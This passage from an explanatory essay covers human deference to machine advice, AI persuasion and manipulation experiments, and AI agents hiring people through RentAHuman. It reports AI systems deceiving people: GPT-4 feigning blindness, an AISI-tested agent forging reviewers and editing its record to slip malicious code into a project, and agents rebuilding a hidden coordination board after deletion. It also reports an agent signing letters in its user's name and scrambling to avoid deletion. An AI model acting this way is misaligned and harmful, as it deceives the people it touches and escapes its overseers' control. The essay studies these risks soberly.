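*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with higher, though imagined, stakes. Participants played someone deciding on drone strikes, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

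The robot agreed or disagreed at random. It introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. Participants did not find out during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Right before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
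| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People's accuracy was well above chance at first, but fell close to chance, or below it, after the robot contradicted them. They changed their decisions about firing just as often, 61.9% of the time when the robot disagreed in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. They were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they seem to have taken the deaths seriously.

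The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized robot in the room had no more effect than a projected one. In the second experiment, people changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid on the screen and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed text. An instruction on an ordinary screen could therefore have nearly the same effect as one from a humanoid robot.

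The participants knew that a missile kills, but the robot told them the targets were enemies, which made killing seem permissible. When such a label is false, it works like a cover story given to an unwitting executor. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedure. Their participants were not soldiers, and they had only a brief glimpse of an image to weigh against the robot's view. Someone with a map, a radio and a colleague would have more information to check it against.

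### Wrong advice for doctors and consultants

Experts can check a machine's suggestions against their own knowledge, but this only partly protects them from its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

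The very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell about 40% less than that of the inexperienced, but it still fell a great deal. The AI's suggestions were correct at first, much as a fraudster might complete a few honest transactions before the dishonest one. The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists make such errors at work, because the AI product did not exist, and a hospital might not keep using an aid that is wrong on 12 cases out of 40.

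Language models explain their suggestions, which might make people either less or more likely to defer to them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a possible benefit, that a doctor who can read the reasoning behind a diagnosis is better able to check it. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident wording worsens the bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

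Some evidence suggests that wrong advice from these newer systems misleads doctors too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals used AI support, though not specifically a language model. Correct support raised their chance (presumably meaning the odds) of a right decision about tenfold, and incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without it. The same review says that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to verify, which fits the case of the nurses, who knew less about Astroten than about Valium.

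Office workers make similar mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that the language model GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. GPT-4 is now old, and current models would probably solve that problem. But people have less reason to check a better model's answers, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

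All of this evidence comes from simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked in a real clinic for signs that specialists were copying an AI system that had interviewed their patients beforehand. An automatic classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the system's help from those of doctors who didn't (P = 0.81). Comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment found no significant differences either. These results are encouraging because the doctors were seeing their own patients, but they are weaker evidence about how doctors respond to wrong advice, since the trial did not plant errors. If the system's assessments were mostly sensible, a doctor who copied them might have written much the same notes as one who thought for herself.

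### When people reject a machine's advice

People can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. People seem to give up on a machine more quickly than on a person after the same mistake.

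Doctors sometimes leave good advice unused too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. One possible reason is aversion, and another is that the doctors did not know how to get good answers from the model.

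People particularly resist moral advice from machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants with the robot often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. These written explanations are limited evidence, since few people would describe their own conduct as blind. Still, most of Salem's participants came close to describing theirs that way when they explained why they had obeyed a robot. The military participants may have been more resistant because they knew they were facing a moral question. Holbrook's participants only had to say what was in a picture, though lives supposedly depended on it. A planner who controls a machine would have more success using it to give people false information than to argue for the harmful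 act.

Deference to AI also varies with how much people know about it, though not linearly. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from either a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that shows staff how capable AI is could therefore make some of them more prone to automation bias. However, the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show what effect teaching them would have.

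Differences in the experiments' conditions may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the robot studies. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answers and then had time to choose which forecaster to use. Holbrook's never saw the right answers, and Robinette's had to act in a smoky corridor. Georgia Tech notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Seeing a machine fail probably discourages people from adopting it much more than it stops them from following it once it is in place and they have to act. Unwitting executors are mostly in the second situation. They didn't choose the software, and they rarely find out when it was wrong.

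### Obedience or misplaced trust?

In Holbrook's experiments, trust explains much of the result. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their minds more often when it disagreed. In the second experiment they rated it as better than themselves at the task, at 3.78 out of 5 compared with 2.85. Given that belief, changing their minds was reasonable. Suppose that a person is right with probability *a* and the machine with probability *b*, that their errors are independent, and that there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

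*b*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

When a person and the robot disagree, the robot is more likely to be right whenever its accuracy, *b*, is higher than the person's, *a*. Someone who thinks that she is right 60% of the time and the robot 75% should give the robot a two-thirds chance of being right when they disagree. The real robot was guessing, so *b* was 50%. Participants were right 72.1% of the time, so the robot was right in only about 28% of disagreements. Participants reasoned soundly but overestimated the robot's accuracy.

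Trust explains less of people's compliance in the other experiments. Salem's participants trusted the faulty robot less but still complied. Skitka's students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underrated it but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Some evidence suggests that people hand over responsibility to the machine, as in Milgram's agentic state. Skitka asked the students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Those who agreed more strongly followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but so did those who believed that the aid made them more accurate (0.59). With only 39 people and a questionnaire given after the task, we can't tell which of the two mattered, or whether the students formed these opinions only after following the aid. The Georgia Tech researchers speculate that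 their robot may have become an "authority figure" in the emergency, but their participants might equally have assumed that the robot had information about the building.

"Deference to machines" probably covers several things. Holbrook's participants mostly believed that the machine was right. Skitka's students often didn't look at the gauges, so they saw no disagreement to resolve. Of these studies, only Salem's closely resembles Milgram's. Its visitors noticed that the robot's requests were odd but did as it asked, partly because they were guests in an experiment.

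The difference matters for prevention. Accurate figures on how often a machine fails should help people who overrate it, but Skitka's students already knew that theirs could fail. They needed a design that drew their attention back to the gauges at the right moment. Salem's visitors needed to feel free to refuse or ask questions, just as an employee with a difficult boss does. None of this would have helped the payments officer, because he did look, and the screen was wrong.

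### When someone else controls the display

Skitka's students always had accurate gauges to compare with the aid. An adversary who can change what the gauges show removes that protection.

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged some of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium, at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Analysts widely attribute the software to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the security analyst Ralph Langner, explains that one version recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the control room during the attack, so the plant appeared to the operators to be running properly.

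The operators already had an instruction to step in if the readings became abnormal. Because the false readings looked normal, they followed it by leaving the plant alone. They made an omission error without any automation bias, since even an operator who watched every display closely would have seen nothing wrong. More vigilance might have made matters worse, because an operator who kept checking the false readings would have become more confident that all was well.

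An adversary who falsifies a machine's readings also exploits the trust that accurate readings have built. Years of accurate readings had given the operators good reason to believe the next one, just as years of genuine telephone orders had prepared Hofling's nurses to accept a false one. False readings can also mislead the people who investigate the damage. If they trust the recorded readings, they will look for a faulty part or blame a careless colleague before they suspect the display.

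Only information from outside the falsified system could have exposed the deception, such as an inspection of the machines or a reading from a separately connected instrument. The payments officer also needed outside information, which a telephone call to the supplier would have provided. The two attacks differ most in the resources they required. Falsifying the readings at Natanz took custom software and detailed knowledge of the plant, while the planner in the payment fraud falsified the information on the officer's screen by sending a clerk one message.

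## Can an AI system steer people towards an outcome they do not see?

People planned both the sabotage at Natanz and the payment fraud. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI does the planning. The AI thinks far faster than any human but has no body, only an internet connection, so it acts through people. It places what look like ordinary commercial orders, and it uses payment, blackmail or deception with the right background story to get at least one person to do a simple physical task. That task gives the AI the means to continue without human help.

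Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, offered this as one route he happened to think of, and added that a faster mind might find a better one. Doubts about the technology in his example therefore don't rule out other routes. His claim about people can be examined separately from the technology. It assumes that the AI can plan over several steps, can reach people, and has stories they believe, and that nobody sees enough of the plan to recognise it.

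Researchers have tested the premise about believable stories most thoroughly. Recent AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, provide some evidence on planning and on access to people. Almost no experiments with an AI as the planner have tested the premise that nobody sees the whole plan. Some experiments measure whether an AI can change somebody's opinion and others whether it can steer one choice, but neither shows that it can direct several people towards a hidden end.

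### Changing opinions

Opinions are the easiest of these to study, so there is a lot of evidence about them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants or human persuaders with money at stake. It also cites a 2025 finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of facts, and that tailoring the message to the person or using a larger model matters less.

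This evidence has little bearing on the records clerk in the payment fraud, who didn't need to change her opinion about anything. But DeepMind's researchers also ran their own tests of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which measured what people did as well as what they believed. In the tests, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others chatted with the model, which had a covert goal of pushing them one way. In one version, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other it was instructed not to deceive anyone.

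Participants could then act. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards and got more people to sign a petition, but they did not reliably get more people to donate part of their bonus. On investments, both got more people to stake bonus money on the strategy they had chosen, but not to ask for a meeting with an adviser. On supplements, neither reliably changed what people did. The results differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests a model in one country can't assume it will have the same influence elsewhere.

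The researchers used another language model to search the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet on most measures the more manipulative version was no more successful, and the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. A developer who only counts these tactics could therefore miss many attempts to steer people. The false notice about a supplier's new bank account, for example, need not contain a threat, a guilt trip or a false promise, so the count would probably miss it.

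### Steering one choice

An AI system can also steer a person's choice without arguing for it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this with a simple game in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In each round, a player picks the left or the right square and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before the player picks, the system decides whether each square will pay. It tries to get the player to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. But it has to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it can't reward only the target.

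The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an opponent of this kind. The network learned to predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far, so it could stand in for a human. The researchers then trained a second system, the adversary, by having it play against this stand-in many times. The adversary earned a reward whenever the stand-in chose the target, and so learned by trial and error where to place the smiley faces. Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary. In these games, the stand-in only tracked each person's choices and gave the adversary a running prediction of their next one.

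These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares hold the same number of rewards. In simulated games, the adversary did this by rewarding the target early on and, once the player had settled on it, using up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to pick that square.

Every smiley and sad face was genuine. The adversary only controlled which true information the player saw, much as a planner does when splitting a task. But it needed a good model of the player. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data got the model standing in for human players to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

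Dezfouli and colleagues also tried the method on an investment game. Players decided how much of a sum to entrust to the adversary, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. An adversary rewarded in training for its own earnings repaid generously at first and then cut the repayments sharply. Nobody had programmed that pattern, which is familiar from human fraud. A version rewarded for equal earnings brought the two sides' totals closer together, so the method can be used to make outcomes fairer as well as to exploit people.

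In these games, the players saw only what the adversary showed them, and they had no colleague to ask. People discussing a realistic decision have more to rely on, including their own common sense. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three AI agents, all running on the language model GPT-4o. Each person considered three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as criticism at work. They rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One option was best for the situation, and the other three were harmful, for example because a cheap product came with a costly subscription.

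The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal that awarded 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Share of cases or participants | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
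|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

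The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful switches in purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one. That makes the gap about 27 percentage points instead of 33, which is still large.

Sabour and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a hidden goal is enough to do harm. They base this on the finding that the list of tactics added almost nothing, but the manipulative agent without the list still had the user's personality scores and instructions to reason about that person's emotions and vulnerabilities. The list does seem to have made the agent more conspicuous, at least for purchases. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, so more participants may have been suspicious than said so.

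The purchases in Sabour's study were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by taking bad advice. Someone spending her own money might look for reviews elsewhere. But an unwitting executor usually harms a third party rather than herself, so she has less reason to be wary than a real buyer.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which other people bore the cost. The researchers asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Higher numbers paid more, up to £3 for a six, though only one participant in ten would receive the money. Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice written by either a person or GPT-J, an early and fairly small language model. The table shows the average number reported when participants didn't know which of the two had written the advice.

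| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Be honest, written by AI | 4.00 |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 |
| Report a high number, written by AI | 4.59 |
| Report a high number, written by a person | 4.58 |

Honest reports would average 3.5, so people exaggerated by about 0.5 without advice. The AI's encouragement more than doubled this, while its advice to be honest had no effect. Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference either (the average report was 4.61). When participants had to guess whether the writer was a person or an AI, 401 of 803 were right, which is no better than chance.

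This result supports the premise that an AI can write a believable message, even though GPT-J is far weaker than today's models. But human coders had first screened the texts for clarity, so the experiment doesn't show how often GPT-J produced a usable one. The participants also knew that they were lying and stood to gain from it. Some may have welcomed the advice as an excuse, which someone who unknowingly carries out a harmful plan wouldn't need.

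Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) judged in *Bad machines corrupt good morals* that AI advisers might not yet be more corrupting than human ones. They worried more about people who give a machine a goal and let it choose the method. Such people may cause harm without knowing it, because they never see the harmful step the machine chose.

### From GPT-4 to agents with their own accounts

The best-known early case of an AI system deceiving a worker comes from tests before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, had the model ask a worker on the TaskRabbit marketplace to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. He then solved the CAPTCHA, understanding the task but not knowing that he was doing it for an AI system. A researcher guided the model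 and operated the website for it, so the episode is evidence that GPT-4 could produce a good excuse, but only weak evidence that it could plan.

Three years later, an agent went much further without that kind of help. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

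In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. According to extracts from AISI's technical paper published by the programmer Willison (2026), the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the challenge. It presented its change as a fix for a crash, wrote to both maintainers under invented identities, and created a second account to pose as another person who had reviewed the code.

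An outsider then examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this, then waited a few minutes before posting support from the second account so that the two accounts would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

If the maintainer had accepted it, they would have been an unwitting executor, much like the records clerk, approving what looked like a routine correction. The false reviewer is the most worrying detail, because a careful maintainer who looked for a second opinion would have found a false one. The agent's conduct also looks planned in the sense that matters for the executor, because it responded to one obstacle with a forged confirmation and to the next with another. AISI can't say when or to what extent the agent understood that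 these people were real.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These counts are poor estimates of how often the models take such actions, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

Experts disagree about how to interpret the incident. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made it possible, and that people who deliberately equip agents to do harm are the more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken useful but unauthorised routes, even though the companies have strong financial reasons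 to prevent this.

Mitchell is right that the conditions made trouble more likely. Some faulty prompts made the challenge seem impossible for the agent to solve within the intended limits, and no instruction ruled out deceiving people. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and in some runs agents went beyond their task even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. The staff who set the goal didn't know about the method until their security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, the situation Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan had worried about.

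An agent called Cass did much worse at influencing people. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, November 2026) describes how the mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks. When they asked it to report a pothole, it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her name. They later told it that they would delete it unless its online shop sold a mug by nine the next morning. It wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and the Science Museum, among others, but sold nothing.

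Cass could reach people easily, but that didn't mean they would do what it asked. It was also easy to fool. Fry wrote to it from another number, posing as an engineer called George, and said that its memory was about to disappear and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass handed over its passwords and posted them on a public website. An agent like this would struggle to keep a secret from several helpers who might question it. This was one informal demonstration, though, and other agents may be much harder to trick.

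### Directing several people

None of these cases involved an AI getting several people to do harmless-looking parts of a plan that none of them could see. There seems to be no published experiment on this either. Researchers can't ethically let participants cause real harm, but they could test a harmless version, in which strangers do small errands that add up to something none of them knows about.

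In the closest example so far, AI agents worked with each other rather than with people. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents that took part in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had used one of the company's internal systems as a message board, where they shared assignments and login details over weeks. When the company deleted the board, the agents found another way to re-create it. This was sustained coordination, but the agents weren't deceiving one another about the purpose, and they didn't have to deal with human helpers, who might fall ill, misread an instruction or mention the strange task to a friend.

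A sceptic can reasonably expect most long deceptions to fail, because each additional person might ask a question or compare notes. If each has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, and these chances are independent, a plan involving 10 people has a 60% chance of escaping notice, and a plan involving 50 has only an 8% chance. Every new explanation must also fit the earlier ones. The AISI agent had to add a second identity and then a rebuttal, and each addition gave people more to notice. The institute's alarm went off when the agent used an anonymity network to get round restrictions.

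The experiments give the sceptic another argument. Dezfouli's adversary could practise on a stand-in for the players and saw the result of every choice. In a separate test of attention, it couldn't see how each player was doing and had to decide in advance when to show the rare signals that told players not to respond. Players made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the signals came at random. The effect was modest, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. A planner who works through several strangers, some of whom reply late or not at all, would also have little feedback, and couldn't rehearse the whole plan on real people without risking discovery.

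The sceptic's 5% figure is the weak point in the arithmetic. If every task looks so ordinary that only one person in a thousand would raise the alarm, a plan involving 50 people has a 95% chance of escaping notice. Someone who refuses may not raise the alarm either. In the Kentucky strip-search call, the cook objected and went back to work, and the caller asked for somebody else. An AI system could contact many people at once and drop those who hesitate. Losing them would do little to hinder the plan unless one of them warned the others, as the outsider did publicly when the agent's code turned out to be malicious.

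Large numbers of people can work for a long time towards a goal that is hidden from them, as they did at Oak Ridge. But the government could forbid those workers to discuss their jobs, and an AI system with a few email accounts has no comparable way to stop people talking.

An AI system may not need to deceive everyone involved, because organisations already divide work among people who see only their own part. The sceptic counts every participant as someone who might see through a lie, but in the payment fraud only the clerk was lied to. An AI system that sent the same message would have to deceive only one person once, and the experiments on single choices give some reason to think it could.

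## What changes when AI agents can hire people?

The payment fraud used people who were already at work, but a planner who needs someone to collect a parcel or photograph a building has to recruit that person first. AI systems could not easily do this alone. GPT-4, for example, needed a researcher to operate the TaskRabbit website for it. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software do the recruiting itself. Krook argues that an agent that can hire people gains their physical abilities, such as driving a car or talking to someone face to face.

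### From listing to payment

Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo developed with his co-founder Patricia Tani, as a bare-bones version of freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. The main difference is that AI agents can use it. An agent connects through a programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can send to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools. It can then search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, or post a task and wait for applications. Humans can also post tasks through an ordinary web page.

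RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, describes the rest of the process. The poster states the task, the place and the proof required, and then chooses a worker or lets an agent choose. The worker does the job and sends the proof, such as a photograph. RentAHuman holds the payment until the poster approves the work. If an agent is the poster, the whole exchange could happen without any person on the paying side reading it.

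The worker sees the task's title, description, pay and location, and the poster's display name. She isn't told what the result is for and can't tell whether a person or a program is asking. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 300 of 303 listings were labeled "human", including every listing posted through the API or MCP. One account posted under three names, including "Claude".

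Some listings don't state the purpose of the task. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an offer of €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Someone did it. The task may have been a test, a joke or a piece of art, but the person who did it could not tell from the listing.

Another listing stated only part of its purpose. An agent called Adi offered the WIRED journalist Reece Rogers $110 to take flowers to the AI company Anthropic as thanks for its chatbot, Claude. ITC.ua's *Журналіст два дні працював на ШІ з платформи RentAHuman* reports that the note to go with the flowers named an AI startup that the listing had not mentioned. Rogers learned from later messages, before he had delivered anything, that the thank-you was an advertisement, and only some free publicity was at stake.

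### A count of 303 listings

Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on the afternoon of 20 February 2026. Of these, 204 had come through the web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The researchers call the API and MCP programmatic channels, and together they accounted for 99 listings (32.7%). They see this as a lower bound, because software can also operate a web browser.

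Each researcher separately judged whether each listing was relevant to security, and they then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.86 for relevance and 0.81 for the class of abuse. But they also report disagreeing on 24 listings in the first round, and with that many disagreements kappa can't be higher than about 0.84. If about one listing in six was relevant, as their final count suggests, kappa would be nearer 0.7, which is still reasonable agreement.

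| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier with location data |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | A request for "OTP" assistance |
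| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Signing up to a cryptocurrency exchange through a link |

The median price of $25 per worker is for all the listings except two joke offers of about a million dollars each, although the study's abstract gives it as the median for these abuses.

Most of the classes don't involve unwitting executors. Someone who attends interviews under another person's profile, with a request for "discretion and confidentiality", knows she is deceiving an employer. A person opening dozens of email accounts for a stranger probably suspects something. Only the reconnaissance class consists mainly of tasks that look innocent to the worker, and many may have been innocent. Seven of its 12 tasks came from one automated system that asked people to telephone an organisation, in at least some cases a public library, and report back, for instance on its opening hours. In another listing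 that both researchers judged relevant to security, an agent called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

A task to find a named person in San Francisco and meet them in person is more worrying. Either a stalker or an old friend might post it. The researchers could see only the listing, as a worker would.

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to the same listings. The rules flagged requests to open accounts (8 listings), shared login details (4), contact or payment outside the platform (18), one-time passcodes (1), secrecy or impersonation (2), campaigns to gain followers (5), and many openings at low pay (35). Some listings triggered more than one rule, so the total was 52 listings (17.2%). The researchers counted 51 of these as abuse and one as a false alarm.

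That result is probably inflated. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings, then tested the rules on the same listings. They also changed two borderline labels to "security-relevant" after the rules had flagged those listings. The six classes contain at most 35 listings, so at least 16 of the 51 abuse cases fall outside them.

Even if the figures are right, the rules mostly catch posters who make little effort to hide what they want. None checks whether an ordinary errand serves a harmful purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar call the rules a minimum and accept that a careful poster could evade them. At the time, though, the site left up requests to create accounts in bulk with shared passwords and appeared to have no screening at all, so the rules are still useful.

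### How many of the employers were machines?

A listing posted through a programming interface may not come from an autonomous AI, since a person can write a script that posts a hundred tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this but point to further signs of automation. Consecutive listings from the programmatic channels were less than a minute apart 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the web page. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical.

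One system also told workers to send some results to an address that always leads back to the computer that opens it. This suggests that nobody read the listing before it was posted. The researchers treat it as a sign of a closed loop, in which software collects the answers without human review, but it is weaker evidence of that, because a worker who used the address would have reached only her own machine.

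In the most suggestive cases, agents may have done more than their owners expected. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a program for writing code, and the researchers think the developer may not have known. Another agent offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body." A person could still have posted any of these tasks. The researchers found no case in which an attacker hijacked somebody else's agent and used it to hire people.

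Reporters who tried the site mostly found marketing. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that every task Rogers tried in two days turned out to be advertising for AI startups. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 to hold a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", and says the site is probably just a gimmick. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reports that Gizmodo found the founder worked for one of the "real companies" he said were using the site.

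In October 2026, someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign saying "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé reports that Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the platform, made the $70 offer. Weiler used AI as a cover story, though a harmless and fairly transparent one.

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, examined 779 listings and found that 676 (87%) were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". He warned that nobody can verify these labels from the public data, and Mehta and Deshkumar's sample shows how misleading they can be. So there is good evidence that software posts some of the tasks, but very little that it decides what they are for, and the worker may not know the purpose in either case.

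### Abuse on older freelance sites

People were buying this kind of help long before they had AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite studies from 2011 and 2012 that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as opening accounts, solving CAPTCHAs or manipulating social media. On RentAHuman, the share was about 12% by the researchers' six classes, or 17% by the count they used for the rules. The definitions differ, but these figures don't suggest that a site built for AI agents attracts more abuse than one built for humans.

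Prices were low then too. One earlier study found CAPTCHA solving sold for as little as $1 per thousand. Another found that underground merchants had registered 10–20% of all Twitter accounts later flagged as spam.

Mehta and Deshkumar nevertheless call RentAHuman a new "offensive primitive", meaning a basic building block for attacks. Their own comparison makes the change look more gradual. They say Fiverr and Upwork are on the open web, hold payments and accept almost any task, and offer at least partial access for software and partial physical reach. RentAHuman has all five features in full. Programs can use it more easily, but a planner with a person to manage an Upwork account could already have done much the same.

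Older sites at least publish limits. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids people who post tasks from collecting workers' personal details, generating referral traffic or phishing. Several of the RentAHuman listings would have broken such rules. But rules need enforcement, and a ban on phishing doesn't cover a request to photograph a doorway.

### What becomes easier for a planner

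Finding people takes much less effort. The recruiters in Ukraine had to look for teenagers on Telegram and win them over, whereas RentAHuman listings attracted a median of 29 applications each. Even a suspicious request to open an email account and register it with a telephone service, for $15, drew 87 applicants.

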